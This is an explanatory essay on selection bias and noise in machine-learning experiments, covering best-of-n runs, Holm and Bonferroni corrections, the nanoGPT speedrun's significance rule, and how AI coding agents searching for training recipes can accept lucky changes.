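If a researcher compares the best of ten runs of a new method with a single run of an equally good old one, the new method will win 10 times out of 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best. Reporting the best run of both methods doesn't make the comparison fair if one method had more runs. The best of 100 runs beats the best of 10 by about one standard deviation on average. Even with equal numbers of runs, the less consistent method has an advantage. If two methods have the same average but one has twice the spread, the best run of the more variable method will typically look better.

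Picking a checkpoint by its test score has the same effect. In Heineman and colleagues' language-model runs, accuracy on one benchmark spanned 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints, so the best checkpoint would have looked roughly 0.8 points better than the average one.

When the runs use different hyperparameters, part of the best score's lead is real. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ points, and the best of the 20 is on average about $1.87\times0.5=0.93$ points above the mean. Real differences between settings account for 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the variance, so on average 36% of that lead, or about 0.34 points, is real and the other 0.60 points are luck.

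Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this luck, as long as the researcher reports only the new runs. Averaging the winning run with four new ones would leave a fifth of the luck, or 0.12 points, in the result. New seeds don't help if the setting happens to suit the particular test items, because every new run is tested on the same items. Researchers can avoid that by choosing the setting on validation data and using the test set only once.

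### Testing many ideas at once

The same problem affects significance tests. If a researcher tests $m$ useless ideas at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^m$$

which is 64% for 20 ideas. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, Holm's method gives 0.016, 0.045, 0.06 and 0.2, so two results stay below 0.05. With Bonferroni, only one does.

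Both corrections require counting everything the researcher tried, including abandoned ideas. Confirming the winner with fresh seeds does not require this count, because it is a single comparison that the researcher chose before seeing the new scores.

### A race to a fixed loss

The nanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan started in 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The model has to reach a validation loss of 3.28. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) took this target from a replication of the language model GPT-2 that needed 45 minutes. According to an April 2026 analysis by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes after 77 records.

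The rules forbid changes to the training and validation text. Because loss varies between runs, entrants must submit enough runs to show, with a p-value below 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. The natural test for this is a one-sided t-test. For $n$ runs with average loss $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, it uses

$$t=\frac{3.28-\bar x}{s/\sqrt n}$$

With ten runs, $t$ has to be at least 2.82.

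This test compares a recipe with the target rather than with the previous record. In 2026, the blogger djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried dozens of ideas before one, an adjustable correction to the output of the attention layers, gave them a record. They screened most ideas with one run and then eight runs, and used ten runs for the final results in the table.

| Recipe | Steps | Average seconds | Average loss | Standard deviation of loss |
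|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Old record, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New recipe | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

The blog post's p-value of 0.0014 comes from testing the new recipe's loss against the target of 3.28 ($t=4.07$), but the post reports it as the p-value for the improvement in loss over the old record. Welch's test between the old and new losses gives $t=1.34$ and a p-value of about 0.20, so there is little evidence that the new recipe ends with a lower loss than the old one.

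The contest is about time, and the new recipe was 0.55 seconds faster, a difference of more than seven standard errors. The correction itself also clearly helps, because when both recipes ran for 1,410 steps, the new one's loss was 0.0045 lower, about ten standard errors. A further 11 runs on other hardware also passed the test against the target, with a p-value of about 0.006.

A step count also depends on how many runs the entrant does. With a standard deviation of 0.00145, the average loss has to be 0.0033 below the target to pass with four runs, but only 0.0006 below with 40. Cutting 30 steps from the old record raised its loss by 0.00375, or 0.000125 per step. An entrant who used 40 runs instead of four could therefore cut about 22 steps without improving the method.

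Selection can still let a few recipes pass by luck. One in 100 recipes with a true average of exactly 3.28 will pass, but a recipe with a true average of 3.281 will almost never pass with ten runs. The fixed target therefore limits the error from selection, as long as entrants take the test. Jordan waived the test for changes that only make the software faster, since these should not affect the loss. Later testing showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had true averages of about 3.281. Jordan let them stand because the likely cause was a change he had made while re-timing an earlier record.

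New seeds also can't show whether the methods behind two years of records have become fitted to the validation text, which has never changed. *Modded-NanoGPT* concedes that this objection is hard to refute. It points to a version with 1.5 billion weights that matched GPT-2 of that size on a separate benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for the earlier replication. This is good evidence for the October 2024 recipe, but not for the dozens of records set since. METR adds that the public history shows only the ideas that worked, so nobody can count the failures behind each record.

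### AI agents enter the optimizer track

In 2026 Jordan added a track for optimizers. Entrants must keep the model, data and batch size fixed, and can change only the optimizer and related settings such as the initial weights, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. The record goes to the recipe that reaches 3.28 in the fewest steps, however long each step takes.

*Leaderboard*, a file in which AI agents log their results on this task, lists starting points of 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,500 for Muon. Its rules allow a result to be accepted from a single run if the loss is below 3.275. One run gives no estimate of the standard deviation, and this rule keeps the false positive rate below 1% only if the standard deviation is below about 0.0021. The standard deviations in djdumpling's table are well below that limit, but results from an unusual optimizer could vary more.

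In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave the speedrun to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, with around 100 interventions by people. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

The agents had to confirm their results over several seeds, so this record is not just the luckiest of 10,000 runs. One candidate with 2,950 steps was run 31 times. But the search accepted some components that did not belong in the recipe. The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

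The agents probably also rejected good ideas. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always retune the learning rate before moving on to more specialized settings, so they compared an optimizer with a badly chosen learning rate to a well-tuned one. Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some promising ideas too early, such as Shampoo and SOAP. A partial version of SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, which can hide an optimizer's advantage.

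Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the company had run 153 such searches with 18 models by August. The best result, by Anthropic's Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726. The human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600.

This ranking uses each model's best result, so it favors long searches. Fable 5 searched for 8.7 days and the runner-up, Opus 5, for 2.9 days. Fable 5 led by 194 steps at the end but by only 35 after the first 24 hours. Kimi K3's results differed by 44 steps depending on its harness, the software through which it runs commands and keeps notes. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of harness had little effect compared with the noise in the experiment. Each record was verified with eight seeds, which shows that the recipe works but not that the model would find an equally good one if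 it searched again. A lead of 35 steps is therefore weak evidence that one model is the better researcher.

### Is a second seed enough?

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents with an explicit rule for handling noise. In one experiment, the agents improved a small language model that trains for five minutes, always starting from the best recipe so far, called the champion. They measured the model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text. If the agents accept a change that only looks better by chance, they make every later comparison against the wrong champion. Gao and colleagues call this champion pollution.

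The rule depends on the noise floor $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs of the same code. If a change beats the champion by more than $2\sigma$, the agents accept it. If it wins by less, they run it with a second seed and accept it only if that run also beats the champion. To estimate $\sigma$, they use pairs of runs of the same code. If the losses in the $n$ pairs differ by $d_1,\dots,d_n$, the estimate is

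$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_n^2}{2n}}$$

The denominator is $2n$ instead of $n$ because the difference between two runs has twice the variance of one run. Seven pairs gave a noise floor of 0.001, and a later experiment gave 0.0007.

The agents accepted seven improvements in 75 experiments, and three of these were smaller than either estimate. The smallest, 0.00042, came from shortening the stretch of text that some attention layers can see. A second seed confirmed it, but this is weak evidence. If a change has no effect and the champion's recorded loss equals its true average, each run has a 50% chance of beating the champion. The table gives the chance that the agents accept a change, for a noise floor of 0.001.

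| True effect of the change | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Worse by 0.0005 | 10% |
| None | 26% |
| Better by 0.0005 | 50% |

The champion's recorded loss may also be lower than its true average by chance, since it won an earlier comparison. If it is one standard deviation lower, the agents accept only about 3% of useless changes, but also only about 10% of changes that improve the average loss by 0.0005. The rule's error rates therefore depend on the size of this gap, which the agents don't know.

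Even if 0.00042 is the average gain over both seeds, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{1/2+1}$, or about 0.0012, because the champion's loss comes from a single run. The 95% interval runs from 0.0020 worse to 0.0028 better. Detecting a gain this small with 80% power would take about 89 runs of each version, or 44 with the lower noise estimate. On one GPU, that is 7 to 15 hours of training to test a single step of the search, and the whole search took 6.4 hours.

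This change may plausibly have helped anyway. Shorter attention is faster, so five minutes of training fit 2.2% more optimizer steps, and an earlier change of the same kind had also seemed to help. But that argument is based on how the change works, and the second seed adds little to it.

Selection affects the study's larger comparisons too. In a second experiment, the team started from an earlier champion and accepted seven improvements, while a single agent found none. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting champion against the noise floor, not a new training idea. Gao and colleagues also repeated the original search and got final losses of 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795. Their main comparison is between 0.9777 for the team, which equals the best of these three results, and 0.9790 for a single agent. Using the average of the three searches, 0.9784, as the team's result reduces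 its lead from 0.0013 to 0.0006.

### Does every step need proof?

One can reply that a search only has to find a good recipe, so it doesn't need to prove that each change helps. Spending 89 runs on one tiny gain also leaves less compute for other ideas. According to the table, the agents are five times as likely to accept a slightly helpful change as a slightly harmful one. The accepted changes therefore improve the recipe on average, as long as harmful proposals of that size are less than five times as common as helpful ones.

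The researcher can then test the final recipe against the starting one with fresh seeds. In Gao and colleagues' first experiment, the loss fell from 0.9948 to 0.9777, a drop 17 times the size of the noise floor. Three new runs of each recipe would be enough to confirm an improvement of that size. The three doubtful steps account for only 9% of the drop, so most of the improvement would remain even if all three were useless.

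This is a good defense of the search, but it supports only the recipe as a whole. It doesn't show which components help, and some may do harm, as Prime Intellect found. Someone who copies just the shorter attention into another model can't take the recipe's overall improvement as evidence that it will help there. To find out what a component contributes, a researcher has to compare the final recipe with and without it, which takes as many runs as testing it properly at the start would have. Removing whatever looks useless after one run would repeat the selection problem.

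### A lucky program

Fresh seeds also test only one program for an idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, studied what happens when someone implements the same idea again. They gave AI agents short descriptions of ideas for improving a classifier for tabular data, such as filtering the input features, and had the agents write several programs for each idea. They chose the idea with the best average over five programs and kept its best program. Then they tested that program and 12 newly written programs for the same idea on new data. The table gives the average gain over the original classifier on 18 tasks, in percentage points of accuracy. One group of agents worked under tight limits and the other had more freedom.

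| | Limited agents | Freer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Chosen program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second includes ordinary selection bias, although the programs also had slightly more training data in the final test. The scores dropped by another 0.38 and 0.45 points from the second row to the third because much of the chosen programs' advantage on new data came from how the agents had written them rather than from the idea. New seeds would rarely have revealed this, because at least 69% of the programs in every group scored the same with all three seeds. The gain in the second row is what to expect from reusing the code, and implementing the idea again should give only the smaller gain in the third.

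The size of this difference is uncertain. The 95% intervals are 0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12 points, and a few tasks account for most of the difference. On the median task, it was only 0.03 points for the limited agents and 0.02 for the freer ones. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that followed the description faithfully, the average difference for the freer agents was 0.33 points, and leaving out one task reduced it to 0.01.
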